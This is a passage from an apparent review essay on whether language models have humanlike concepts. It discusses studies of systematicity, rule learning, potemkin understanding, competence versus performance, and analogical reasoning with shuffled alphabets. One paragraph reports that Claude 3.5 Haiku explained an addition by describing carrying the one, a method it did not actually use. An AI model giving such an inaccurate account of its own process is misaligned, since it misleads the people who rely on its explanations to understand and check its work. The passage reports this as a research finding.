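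A logician who is never misled by a believable conclusion still has the concept of validity. If human errors were a sign of having the concept, losing them would be a sign of lacking it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would understand validity less well than Chinchilla. Differences from people matter more to whether a concept is humanlike. People use "if" differently for payments and for pizza, and a model that can't make that distinction is missing part of how people use the word.

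The students who accepted bad arguments about cigarettes and misread the sentence about Anna are counterexamples to the claim that a system that uses a shortcut can't also have the concept. They show that the two can coexist, but showing that they do in a particular model takes evidence about that model, such as the probes and retraining used on BERT.

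## Whether a concept carries over to new wording and new content

Tests that catch a shortcut often leave open what else a model has. Researchers can also look for the concept itself, by checking whether an ability extends to all the cases it should cover. For example, someone who understands that a person facing north will face south after turning around should also know that a person facing south will end up facing north. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, credit this example to a 1988 paper by Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that thinking works by combining reusable parts. One rule covers every case:

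new direction = (old direction + 180°) mod 360°

Here north is 0°, south is 180°, and "mod 360°" means starting again from 0° after a full circle. The rule turns north into south, south into north and east into west. If a system had only memorized "north, turn around, south", we would have no reason to expect it to get the others right. Applying the rule to all these directions shows the same systematicity that lets anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" understand "Paul loves Jerry".

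Language models sometimes fail to apply what they have learned when the wording changes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such failure, the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". For example, models can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. This is a failure to recall something from training, so the same model might still reverse a statement that appears in its prompt.

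There is also evidence that a model can reuse the same parts for different content. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe an experiment on how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is eight months after June?" The model treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts the result to February. The same 28 neurons do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. The researchers had expected the model to use a separate 12-step circle for months. Nikankin and colleagues found many narrow rules in a closely related model, so this shared adder may be only part of how such models add.

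### Learning logical rules from examples

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tests whether models can form a new concept out of familiar logical parts. It uses a task that Piantadosi and colleagues gave to people in 2016. The learner sees a set of up to five objects of different sizes, colors and shapes, says which of them are "wudsy", and is then told the correct answers. Over 25 sets, the learner judges about 75 objects. "Wudsy" might mean "blue", "blue or small, but not both" or "the same shape as a yellow object". The models read descriptions of the objects instead of seeing them.

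Of the 112 rules, 34 need only "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 depend on the rest of the set, so they also need "all" or "some". The first experiment compared ten models with people. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects for some of them.

| Learner | Rules with "and", "or" and "not" | Rules that also need "all" or "some" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
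| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-2 | 70.3% | 70.9% |

Three models did at least as well as people on the simpler rules. The scores on the harder rules are less impressive than they look, because GPT-2, which could take in only 14 sets, scored 70.9%, and people scored only 75.3% after the same number of sets.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule before it labeled each new set. On the simpler rules, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. Loo and colleagues think the rule and the labels probably come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so it could have based the labels on that text. Its accuracy also fell from 98.7% to 93.4% when it had to state a rule, which suggests that it normally used something better than the rules it could state.

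GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the right one for 44.1% of the simpler rules and none of the harder ones. It never used "all" or "some" in a final rule, and instead strung together descriptions of objects that had been wudsy. When the rule was "the only blue circle in the set", it proposed the shortcut "small blue circle", which it had formed during a single prompt and which was right for 98% of the objects.

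In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues tested which account best predicts how people learn. The leading account was a Bayesian "language of thought" model, a program that starts with a stock of logical operators, combines them into possible rules and updates the rules' probabilities as examples arrive. Piantadosi and colleagues had fitted its settings to human answers, so Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on human answers too. On new lists of objects, Gemma predicted 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian model did. A copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the correct answers gave more correct answers itself but predicted only 57.6% of the variation. The first copy must therefore have learned something about when people make mistakes.

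The Bayesian model learned more of the rules than Gemma did, including some that people generally didn't learn, but the way it learned them often differed from the way people did. When Gemma learned a rule, it usually made the same mistakes as people along the way. But it never got far above chance on some rules that people could learn, such as "the same color as another object".

The fourth experiment comes closest to a test of systematicity. Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the fine-tuning, and Gemma predicted people's answers on those rules about as well as a copy trained on all 112. The new rules recombined familiar parts. For example, practice on "a circle or blue, but not both" may have helped with "a circle or not blue, but not both". Two further rules included a new part, the idea of a majority or minority color, and fine-tuning made almost no difference on them.

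Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a neural network could be built to follow logical rules, but said it would merely implement an existing theory. Loo and colleagues argue that Gemma does more than that, because it predicts people better than the existing theory does and the rules GPT-4 states look different. They can't say whether the models' logical operators are more humanlike or only their way of searching for a rule is. Gemma may also predict better partly because it is more flexible, since fine-tuning adjusted about 2% of its roughly seven billion weights, far more numbers than the Bayesian model fits. Like shared errors, the resemblance could also come from imitating human text. Jake Russin, a researcher who wasn't involved, makes this point in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026).

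Other comparisons of human and model learning have mixed results. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and a set of networks on a rule-learning task. Both responded in very similar ways to changes in how varied or repetitive the examples were. But Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, report that people generalized robustly from new material, while fine-tuned language models largely failed to do so. Gemma could draw on logical words that appeared throughout its pretraining, which may be why it did better than the models in that study.

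### Swapping the content and the structure

Logical puzzles are unusual, so Studdiford and Lupyan tested everyday reasoning. They gave 433 short problems, each with two possible answers, to 142 people and 46 models. One problem reads "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali." The answer is still "North of", because turning around doesn't change where Ali is. Replacing Chicago with a painting shouldn't change the answer.

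It did matter to people, who averaged 71% overall. The table shows how their accuracy changed with a problem's content (first two rows) and structure (last two).

| Change to the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Compass directions: a distant landmark becomes a nearby object | 64% | 58% |
| "In front of" or "behind": a distant landmark becomes a nearby object | 75% | 67% |
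| An action that changes an object's state becomes one that doesn't | 92% | 79% |
| An action that moves an object becomes one that doesn't | 88% | 70% |

Changing some single words had far larger effects. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Asking for a cause instead of an outcome could also change whether people answered correctly. They correctly worked out where Ali must be if pushing on a wagon makes it move, but were usually wrong about what happens when Ali pushes on the wagon while sitting in it.

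Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people, averaged 61% and tended to fail on the same kinds of problem as people. Its accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of topic and question type. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 carried the relation over most reliably, scoring 90% and 87%, but they were less humanlike because they avoided many of the mistakes people made.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain the human errors. When a second group of 70 people were later shown the questions they had gotten wrong, they tended to repeat their answers and even defend them. But some of these answers may not be errors. A reader who reads about a stew and then a stove can reasonably assume that Ali is heating the stew, since there is otherwise little reason to mention the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous.

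They then tested which attention heads in the models respond to a problem's content and which respond to its structure. For each problem, they wrote three versions with different content and the same answer, and three with a different structure and the opposite answer. They copied the output of one head at a time from a changed version into the original and measured how much this changed the right answer's lead over the wrong one. A head counts as content-sensitive if copying from the versions with new content has more effect, and as abstraction-sensitive if copying from those with a new structure does. The models had both kinds. Disabling the content-sensitive heads made Gemma's answers less like people's and had the largest such effect, while disabling the abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than disabling heads at random. Results combined across 15 models showed the same pattern.

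Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, though both may also have abstract knowledge. One weakness in the evidence about the models is that content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so disabling them also disrupts later layers that use their output. The researchers didn't match the random heads by layer, and disabling those heads also reduced accuracy. Even a model with a fully general concept of "north of" would need some component to register which objects a sentence mentions.

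### "Potemkin understanding"

A concept should also carry over from talking about it to using it. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it said that the two words don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it passes a test that would prove understanding in a person but still misinterprets the concept. Their main test was whether the model could define the concept correctly. Because a correct definition is weak evidence on its own, they also tried requiring several correct yes-or-no answers. Models that met this stricter standard did only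 modestly better on further questions.

The models might have had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or several conflicting ones. To find out, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate prompt to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o's answers conflicted 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding.

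This explanation doesn't fit every model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, contradicted itself only 2% of the time, yet it failed 39% of the tasks that asked for an example of a concept and 52% of the tasks that asked it to edit one. Most of those failures must have another cause. Some tasks had extra constraints, such as how many players a game should have, and a model could break one of these while still understanding the concept.

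A second, automated test had models write new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The grades, including those for some answers the models had deliberately made slightly incorrect, were wrong 31% of the time. In one case, Claude 3.5 knew what second cousins are and correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, but then did not grade that answer as correct. Many people who know what a cousin is would also make mistakes with this family tree.

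Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would combine right and wrong answers as the models do, but they judged this from examples, without giving people the tasks. There is some evidence against their claim. Studdiford and Lupyan cite a 2013 study in which people who could correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for odd. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that people with certain clinical profiles can identify what someone else believes but fail to use it to predict what that person will do.

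Queloz and Beckmann accept that explaining a concept and applying it usually go together in people, but reply that this needn't hold for models, where separate mechanisms may support each. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another computes its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the one, a sound method that it didn't use. Queloz and Beckmann argue that GPT-4o's knowledge of rhyme was real, because it could explain the scheme and spot the error, and that the failed poem doesn't show what went wrong inside the model.

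This is a good answer to the charge that the understanding is an illusion, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the model's concepts are humanlike. If one mechanism defines rhyme and another writes poems, the model may have no single representation of rhyme that it uses for both.

Later models have also failed to do what they can correctly describe. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on a game in which competing businesses choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy about 30% of the time and almost never carried it out. GPT-5-mini carried it out more often, up to 25.9% of the time with one type of prompt.

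The best current models can apply a definition given in the prompt, even when it conflicts with a word's usual meaning. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), GPT-6 Astra followed such definitions on 99.8% of 1,244 items and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, compared with 63.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Following a definition in the prompt is easier than using one without a reminder, so these scores don't show that the gap Mancoridis and colleagues measured has closed.

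### How much inconsistency a concept allows

A single inconsistent answer doesn't show that a concept is missing, since the people who misjudged whether 798 is even still have the concept of an even number. A more reasonable standard allows errors but considers where they occur and whether they can be corrected. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that someone who gets the question about the painting wrong can reconsider and see the mistake. A model that does the same when given the chance gives better evidence of having the concept than one that changes its answer whether or not it was right.

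How many errors are too many depends on how many people make under the same conditions. For potemkin understanding, the figure to compare is

P(misuses the concept | defines it correctly)

Researchers could ask people to define slant rhyme, keep those who get it right, and give them the same word pairs as the models, with the same instructions and graders. If people misjudged about a quarter of the pairs, as the models did, the models' errors would be no evidence that they lack the concept. An error rate of 2% among people would support the claim, currently unsupported, that models fail in a way humans don't. Researchers should also compare answers on individual pairs, because people and models could have the same error rate but make different mistakes.

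In Studdiford and Lupyan's study of everyday reasoning, people missed 29% of the problems and GPT-5.2 missed 13%. Anyone who credits people with a concept of "north of" therefore can't deny it to GPT-5.2 based on its error rate alone.

In *XCOMPS*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested in 17 languages whether Llama-3.1-8B knows, for example, that a toaster rather than a coffee maker is used for heating food. The model did worse in languages with less training data, and they conclude that its grasp of concepts doesn't carry over fully between languages. But a person with weak Hungarian would also do badly on the test in Hungarian, even if they knew what a toaster is for. A fair comparison would be with people whose Hungarian is about as good as the model's.

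Some differences between people and language models cannot be removed from a comparison. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that language models know far more than any reader and can recall exact words from many pages earlier, and they call for new experiments on people to measure such gaps. Forgetting may explain why a person contradicts a definition given ten pages ago, but it does not explain the same contradiction in a model that can still repeat the definition word for word.

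## Competence and performance: what a failure shows about what a model knows

Much of the case against humanlike concepts in language models rests on an argument from failure:

1. The model gives wrong answers where a shortcut misleads it.
2. Anything that had the concept would answer correctly there.
3. Therefore, the model doesn't have the concept.

The argument is valid, but its second premise isn't true even of people. The students who said that Anna dressed the baby knew what "Anna dressed" means. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's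 beliefs because the question's wording confuses her.

The premise that anything with the concept would answer correctly is more plausible if we add "unless something else interfered." But then anyone making the argument also has to show that nothing else interfered, which is usually the hard part.

Success is just as ambiguous, since a student can pass a test by cheating. Millière and Buckner call performance "defeasible" evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it. How much a wrong answer says about a concept depends on a ratio:

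P(wrong answer | no concept) / P(wrong answer | concept)

Suppose a model without the concept gets 90% of the items wrong and a model with it gets 10% wrong. A wrong answer is then nine times as likely from the model without the concept, so it is good evidence that the concept is missing. If confusing instructions make the model with the concept get 60% wrong, a wrong answer is only 1.5 times as likely from the model without it, and is very weak evidence. Shortcuts weaken the evidence from right answers in the same way. If a shortcut lets a model without the concept get 80% right, while a model with it gets 90% right, a right answer is hardly any evidence that a model has the concept.

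In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, so that using the terms doesn't assume that a model has a mind. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches the standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. They argue that researchers are quick to explain away a model's successes but treat its failures as proof that an ability is missing. They consider this a sign of anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without justification and refusing to recognize abilities that differ from ours. This criticism doesn't apply to all researchers, since McCoy and colleagues suspected as early as 2019 that BERT had the grammar it failed to use on HANS.

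### Three kinds of obstacle

An auxiliary factor is a cause of failure that isn't part of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds that affect language models.

An auxiliary task demand is extra work that the test adds. A model may distinguish good sentences from bad ones and still have trouble following an instruction to answer "1" or "2". Researchers can easily overlook such demands because work that is trivial for people may not be for a model.

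A computational bottleneck limits how much processing a model can do before it answers, without adding a separate task. Millière and Rathkopf compare it to making a student do a math problem without pen and paper. A model that has to answer immediately can pass the question through its layers only once, and theoretical work shows that such a model can't solve many problems that take several steps. Millière and Rathkopf demonstrated the effect on an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. One question describes someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to say what was too big. After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", but after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". This is one example chosen as an illustration, but the question and the model's weights were the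 same for both answers.

Mechanistic interference occurs when a network has a mechanism that could solve the problem, but another process in the same network disrupts it. For example, in the networks trained on modular addition, memorized answers disrupted a general method. Researchers can remove a task demand by rewriting the test that creates it, but interference comes from the network itself and may persist however they ask the question.

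When a shortcut interferes, this excuse amounts to the coexistence hypothesis. Researchers therefore can't assume interference to defend coexistence. They have to find the mechanism behind the ability and show that it works when the shortcut doesn't interfere. Millière and Rathkopf accept this requirement. They consider the objection that an ability so easy to disrupt is merely fragile, and answer that if researchers can isolate the mechanism, it exists even when another process determines the model's answer.

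### Asking a model about grammar

Researchers can test whether a model knows grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, such as "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Because a language model assigns a probability to any string of words, they can also check directly whether the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose between two last words (such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the"), judged single sentences, and compared pairs of sentences. For each task, Hu and Levy wrote three prompts that differed in how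 closely they resembled plain word prediction.

Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best when the prompt instructed it to. Answers to prompts agreed less with the probabilities the further the prompts and tasks were from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They suggest that competence corresponds to the information in the probabilities, and performance to how the model responds to prompts.

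Part of the gap arises because a model that judges one sentence at a time must also decide how good a sentence has to be to deserve a "yes". Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 80% after a good sentence and 70% after a bad one. It distinguishes the two, but it says yes to both, so it scores the same as if it had guessed. Showing both sentences in the same prompt avoids this problem, and it raised the accuracy of every model that had been scoring above chance.

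Hu and Levy quote an objection by the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that the distinction doesn't apply to language models and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". People who get lost in a long sentence can recover with more time. A language model computes the same probabilities from the same text every time, so Katzir concludes that more time wouldn't help it. This reasonably described models that answer immediately, but it doesn't fit models that write out their reasoning, because what they write becomes part of the text they compute the next probabilities from. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, made far fewer errors about pairs of scientists when it reasoned more.

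### Extra demands and smaller models

Child psychologists have long argued over whether young children lack an ability or only fail the test for it, because a test's extra demands tend to hurt younger children more. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted the same pattern for weaker models. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none instruction-tuned, on more and less demanding forms of each kind of problem.

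For grammar and word prediction, the more demanding test asked the model a question, and the easier one read its probabilities directly. For reasoning, the more demanding test required the model to write the answer, and the easier one only required it to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The reasoning problems were number patterns and trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50.

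Where answers were simply right or wrong, they measured the gap between the two forms in log odds:

gap = ln[p_easy / (1 − p_easy)] − ln[p_hard / (1 − p_hard)]

Here p_easy and p_hard are the model's accuracy on the two forms. For word prediction they compared the log probabilities of the right word.

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for everything except the trick questions. The Pythia models were an exception on both kinds of reasoning, and Hu and Frank suspect this is because they had trained on much less text. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training. On number patterns and word prediction, the less demanding form of the test revealed the ability earlier in training.

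For the reasoning problems, however, guessing could produce the same pattern. A model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest gets 20% right when it has to write the answer and 60% when it chooses between two options, a gap of 1.79 in log-odds. A model that knows 80% gets 80% and 90%, a gap of 0.81. The gap shrinks with knowledge even though neither model has hidden ability. The results for grammar and word prediction are better evidence, because guessing doesn't score higher on those tasks when the test switches to probabilities.

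The trick questions also show that an undemanding test can lead us to overestimate what a model understands. The small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they much preferred other answers. Someone who compared only $1.50 and $3 might have concluded that the models understood the question.

### Preparing models as researchers prepare people

Comparisons between language models and people are misleading if only the people get help with the task. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at choosing verbs in nested sentences. In a sentence such as "The actors that the doctor near the lawyers knows are tired", "knows" has to agree with "doctor" although "lawyers" is closer.

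According to Millière and Rathkopf, the people in that study received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received none. The researcher Andrew Lampinen later added a few examples to the models' prompts to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The models probably learned the grammar in pretraining and learned from the examples what kind of continuation to produce. A model is unlikely to learn to match subjects with verbs across several nested clauses from a handful of sentences.

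### The shuffled alphabet

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to identify the obstacle. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 students on most types of this puzzle and credited it with an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

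The puzzles use the ordinary alphabet, which GPT-3 had seen countless times. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) proposed a general control for such familiarity, which is to change an assumption of the task but keep the procedure the same, for example by doing arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. It found that models did worse on the altered version of most tasks, but still better than chance. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West applied the idea to the letter puzzles by shuffling the alphabet. Their alphabet begins "x y l k w b f z t n", so moving the last letter of "b f z t" forward one place gives "b f z n". GPT-3 did much worse than people on these puzzles.

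Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabets more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. They also tested number grids in which the solver fills a blank according to a pattern in the rows and columns. The blank was normally at the bottom right, but in one version it could be anywhere.

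| Puzzle | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter puzzles, simplest kind, all alphabets | 75% | 35% | 45% |
| Number grids, blank at the bottom right | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Number grids, blank anywhere | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Number grids, symbols for numbers | 70% | 79% | 79% |

On the simplest letter puzzles, people did about equally well with every kind of alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger. On harder puzzles the contrast was weaker, because people struggled too. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models' reasoning often isn't robust.

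Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the obstacle was counting. They argued that solving a shuffled puzzle requires converting letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting items in a list. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It often used code to find positions, although nobody had told it to. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about the same rate as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

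The results from one group of ten puzzles, in which the added letter had to skip a place in the alphabet, support the explanation. GPT-4 got nine wrong without using code to find the size of the step, and got the other one right using code. But code didn't help with the 20 puzzles that required repairing a broken sequence. GPT-4 failed them all, although in 16 it followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example.

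Lewis and Mitchell answer that solving the puzzles doesn't require knowing a letter's numerical position. A solver only needs to see that "n" comes after "t" in the alphabet provided, not that "t" is the ninth letter. GPT-4 could do this. When they asked it directly for the letter before or after another one, it was right at least 97% of the time, even with letters that had moved.

The experiment with code also let GPT-4 reason step by step, whereas without code it had to give only the answer. The improvement could therefore have come from easing a computational bottleneck, since GPT-4 no longer had to find the relation in the example and apply it without writing anything down. Testing GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have separated this explanation from the counting one. Either would be an auxiliary factor in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, and they find the counting explanation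 plausible.

The shuffled alphabet was supposed to test whether GPT-4 could find the pattern in unfamiliar material, and the code may also have removed that unfamiliarity. Once the code replaces the letters with their positions, "b f z t" becomes "6 7 8 9", and GPT-4 only has to continue an ordinary number sequence. But GPT-4 chose this translation without any hint, and recognizing that an unfamiliar problem has the same structure as a familiar one is itself a kind of analogy.

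The result with code shows what GPT-4 and a code interpreter can do together, whereas Lewis and Mitchell's result is about GPT-4 alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that an ability a model lacks on its own can appear in the larger system once the model has tools.

GPT-4's accuracy on number grids fell from 81% to 48% when the blank moved. Difficulty with counting doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions of a simple grid. Another obstacle might be responsible, such as having to fill a gap in the middle of a text instead of continuing it. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately tested only simple prompts without step-by-step reasoning, so their results don't show whether such reasoning would have helped. All the models in this dispute date from early 2024 or before.

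### Competence by a different method

A model can also succeed on every test and still fail to convince people of its competence, because it doesn't do the task as they do. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any difference from the human method as evidence that the model's method isn't general. They imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition that differs from the one people use. That model can add, but one that relies on a huge table of memorized sums can't, because it has no way to work out a sum outside the table. Whether a model can add depends on how general its method is, regardless of whether people use the same one.

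They see the same mistake in linguistics. Some linguists deny that language models have real grammatical competence because the models learn by predicting words instead of following the rules that linguists attribute to people. If competence requires those rules by definition, no test result could show that a model has it. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) argues that it is premature to dismiss the models' relevance to linguistics on such grounds.

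One could argue that human cognition is the right standard for models, because people are the only clear case of thinking in language and models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a starting point for research but not as a requirement. They think researchers should begin by looking for human abilities in models, then revise that list as they learn how models work.

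This defense better supports the claim that a model is competent than the claim that it has humanlike concepts. A model that sorted valid arguments from invalid ones by a fully general method unlike ours would be competent at logic. It might still lack our concept of validity, and its differences from people would be relevant to whether it did. Pointing out those differences isn't chauvinism when the claim under discussion is that the model is like us.

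### Objections to excusing failures

The most obvious worry is that any failure can be excused. A model's defender can blame the prompt, then the answer format, then the lack of time, then an interfering shortcut. It would clearly be wrong to say that the table of memorized sums is competent at addition and only held back by its small size, because a bigger table would add the missing answers rather than release an ability that was already there. But when a network that nobody fully understands improves after a change, it is often unclear whether the change added answers or released an existing ability.

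It is also hard to say what ideal conditions would be for a model. For people, they are roughly those of a fluent speaker who is rested, attentive and under no time pressure. A model has no comparable normal state, and its behavior varies across countless possible prompts. If ideal conditions can include fine-tuning, almost any large network is competent at almost anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) defined competence in terms of "ideal conditions" in an earlier version of their article, but changed this to "fair testing conditions" in the published version. They count conditions as fair if auxiliary factors don't impede the mechanisms for the core competence. This is circular unless there is an independent way to tell the competence from the auxiliary factors.

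By one criterion, the cause of a failure is an obstacle to performance rather than a lack of competence if it lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. Applying this criterion requires knowing which parts produce the successes. Researchers have identified those parts for some simple tasks, but not for most of what models do.

Another objection concerns measures other than a model's answers. A high probability for the right sentence may reflect how common its words are, so careful tests compare sentences that differ in a single word. Information inside the network is even further from an answer. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell good sentences from bad ones from the internal activity of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes scored 97% on syntax, while the same models scored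 56.1% when prompted. They conclude that even probabilities can underestimate competence and that the probe's score could serve as the ground truth.

That claim is too strong, because a probe can learn the task itself or pick up information that the model doesn't use. To address the first problem, He et al. trained a second probe on random numbers assigned to each sentence. If its score is R, they multiply the main probe's score by 2(1 − R), which leaves it unchanged when the second probe only guesses. This would lower the score of a probe that memorizes sentences, but not of one that relies on a surface cue in the network's activity.

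More usefully, they found that instruction tuning significantly improved the models' answers to prompts about grammar but hardly changed the probes' scores. We would expect this if tuning made existing information easier to use.

Finally, an ability that rarely affects behavior may not matter in practice. Someone who relies on a model to read contracts needs good performance, and gains nothing from learning that the model represents negation correctly in its middle layers if its answers don't reflect the word "not". Competence matters to someone who wants to predict or repair the model. A better prompt or a few hundred training examples may bring out an ability the model already has, but may only teach another shortcut if the ability is missing.

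### When an excuse is legitimate

An excuse for a failure is a claim about its cause, so it can be tested like other such claims. A legitimate one should meet three conditions:

1. Removing the obstacle restores success without supplying the answer.
2. The excuse predicts the effect before anyone has seen it.
3. The effect generalizes to cases that played no part in finding or removing the obstacle.

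To check whether a change supplies the answer, researchers can make the same change to a system that lacks the ability. If that system improves just as much, the change probably supplied the answer. Predicting the effect in advance keeps someone defending the model from trying excuses until one fits. Hu and Frank did this by taking their prediction from research on children, although guessing would have produced part of the same pattern. Generalization distinguishes a change that lets a model show an ability from one that only helps with particular items. Lampinen's result does well on this test, because the models handled deeper nesting than the people had faced.

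The excuse for BERT's failure on subject-object swaps is that BERT represented who did what to whom but hadn't learned to use this for inference. This excuse meets all three conditions fairly well. Adding swapped sentences to BERT's training supplied the answer for swaps, but Min and colleagues had reasoned that if the excuse was right, other constructions would improve too. Several did, and a network that ignores word order gained far less from similar retraining. Passives barely improved, however, so the excuse fails for them. It also defends BERT only against the charge that it had no representation of subject and object. Before the extra training, the classifier as a whole couldn't use that representation to judge the swaps.

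The negation results meet the first condition most clearly. Disabling late attention layers adds no information about which animals are amphibians, yet it made the models more accurate on sentences with "not". The results meet the other two conditions less well, because the coexistence hypothesis doesn't predict which layers to disable, and the researchers chose them using the same prompts. Disabling these layers also removed only about a third of Llama 3.1's errors, so the excuse applies to only some of them.

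Correcting for option order gives the weakest support for excusing a model's failures. PriDe doesn't use the right answers, so it can't supply them, but it barely increased the number of stable answers. The model's preference for certain option letters is a good excuse on a minority of questions, such as the one about the radiator. PriDe may not have fully removed that preference on the rest, but the preference doesn't excuse those failures until a better correction makes the answers both stable and right.
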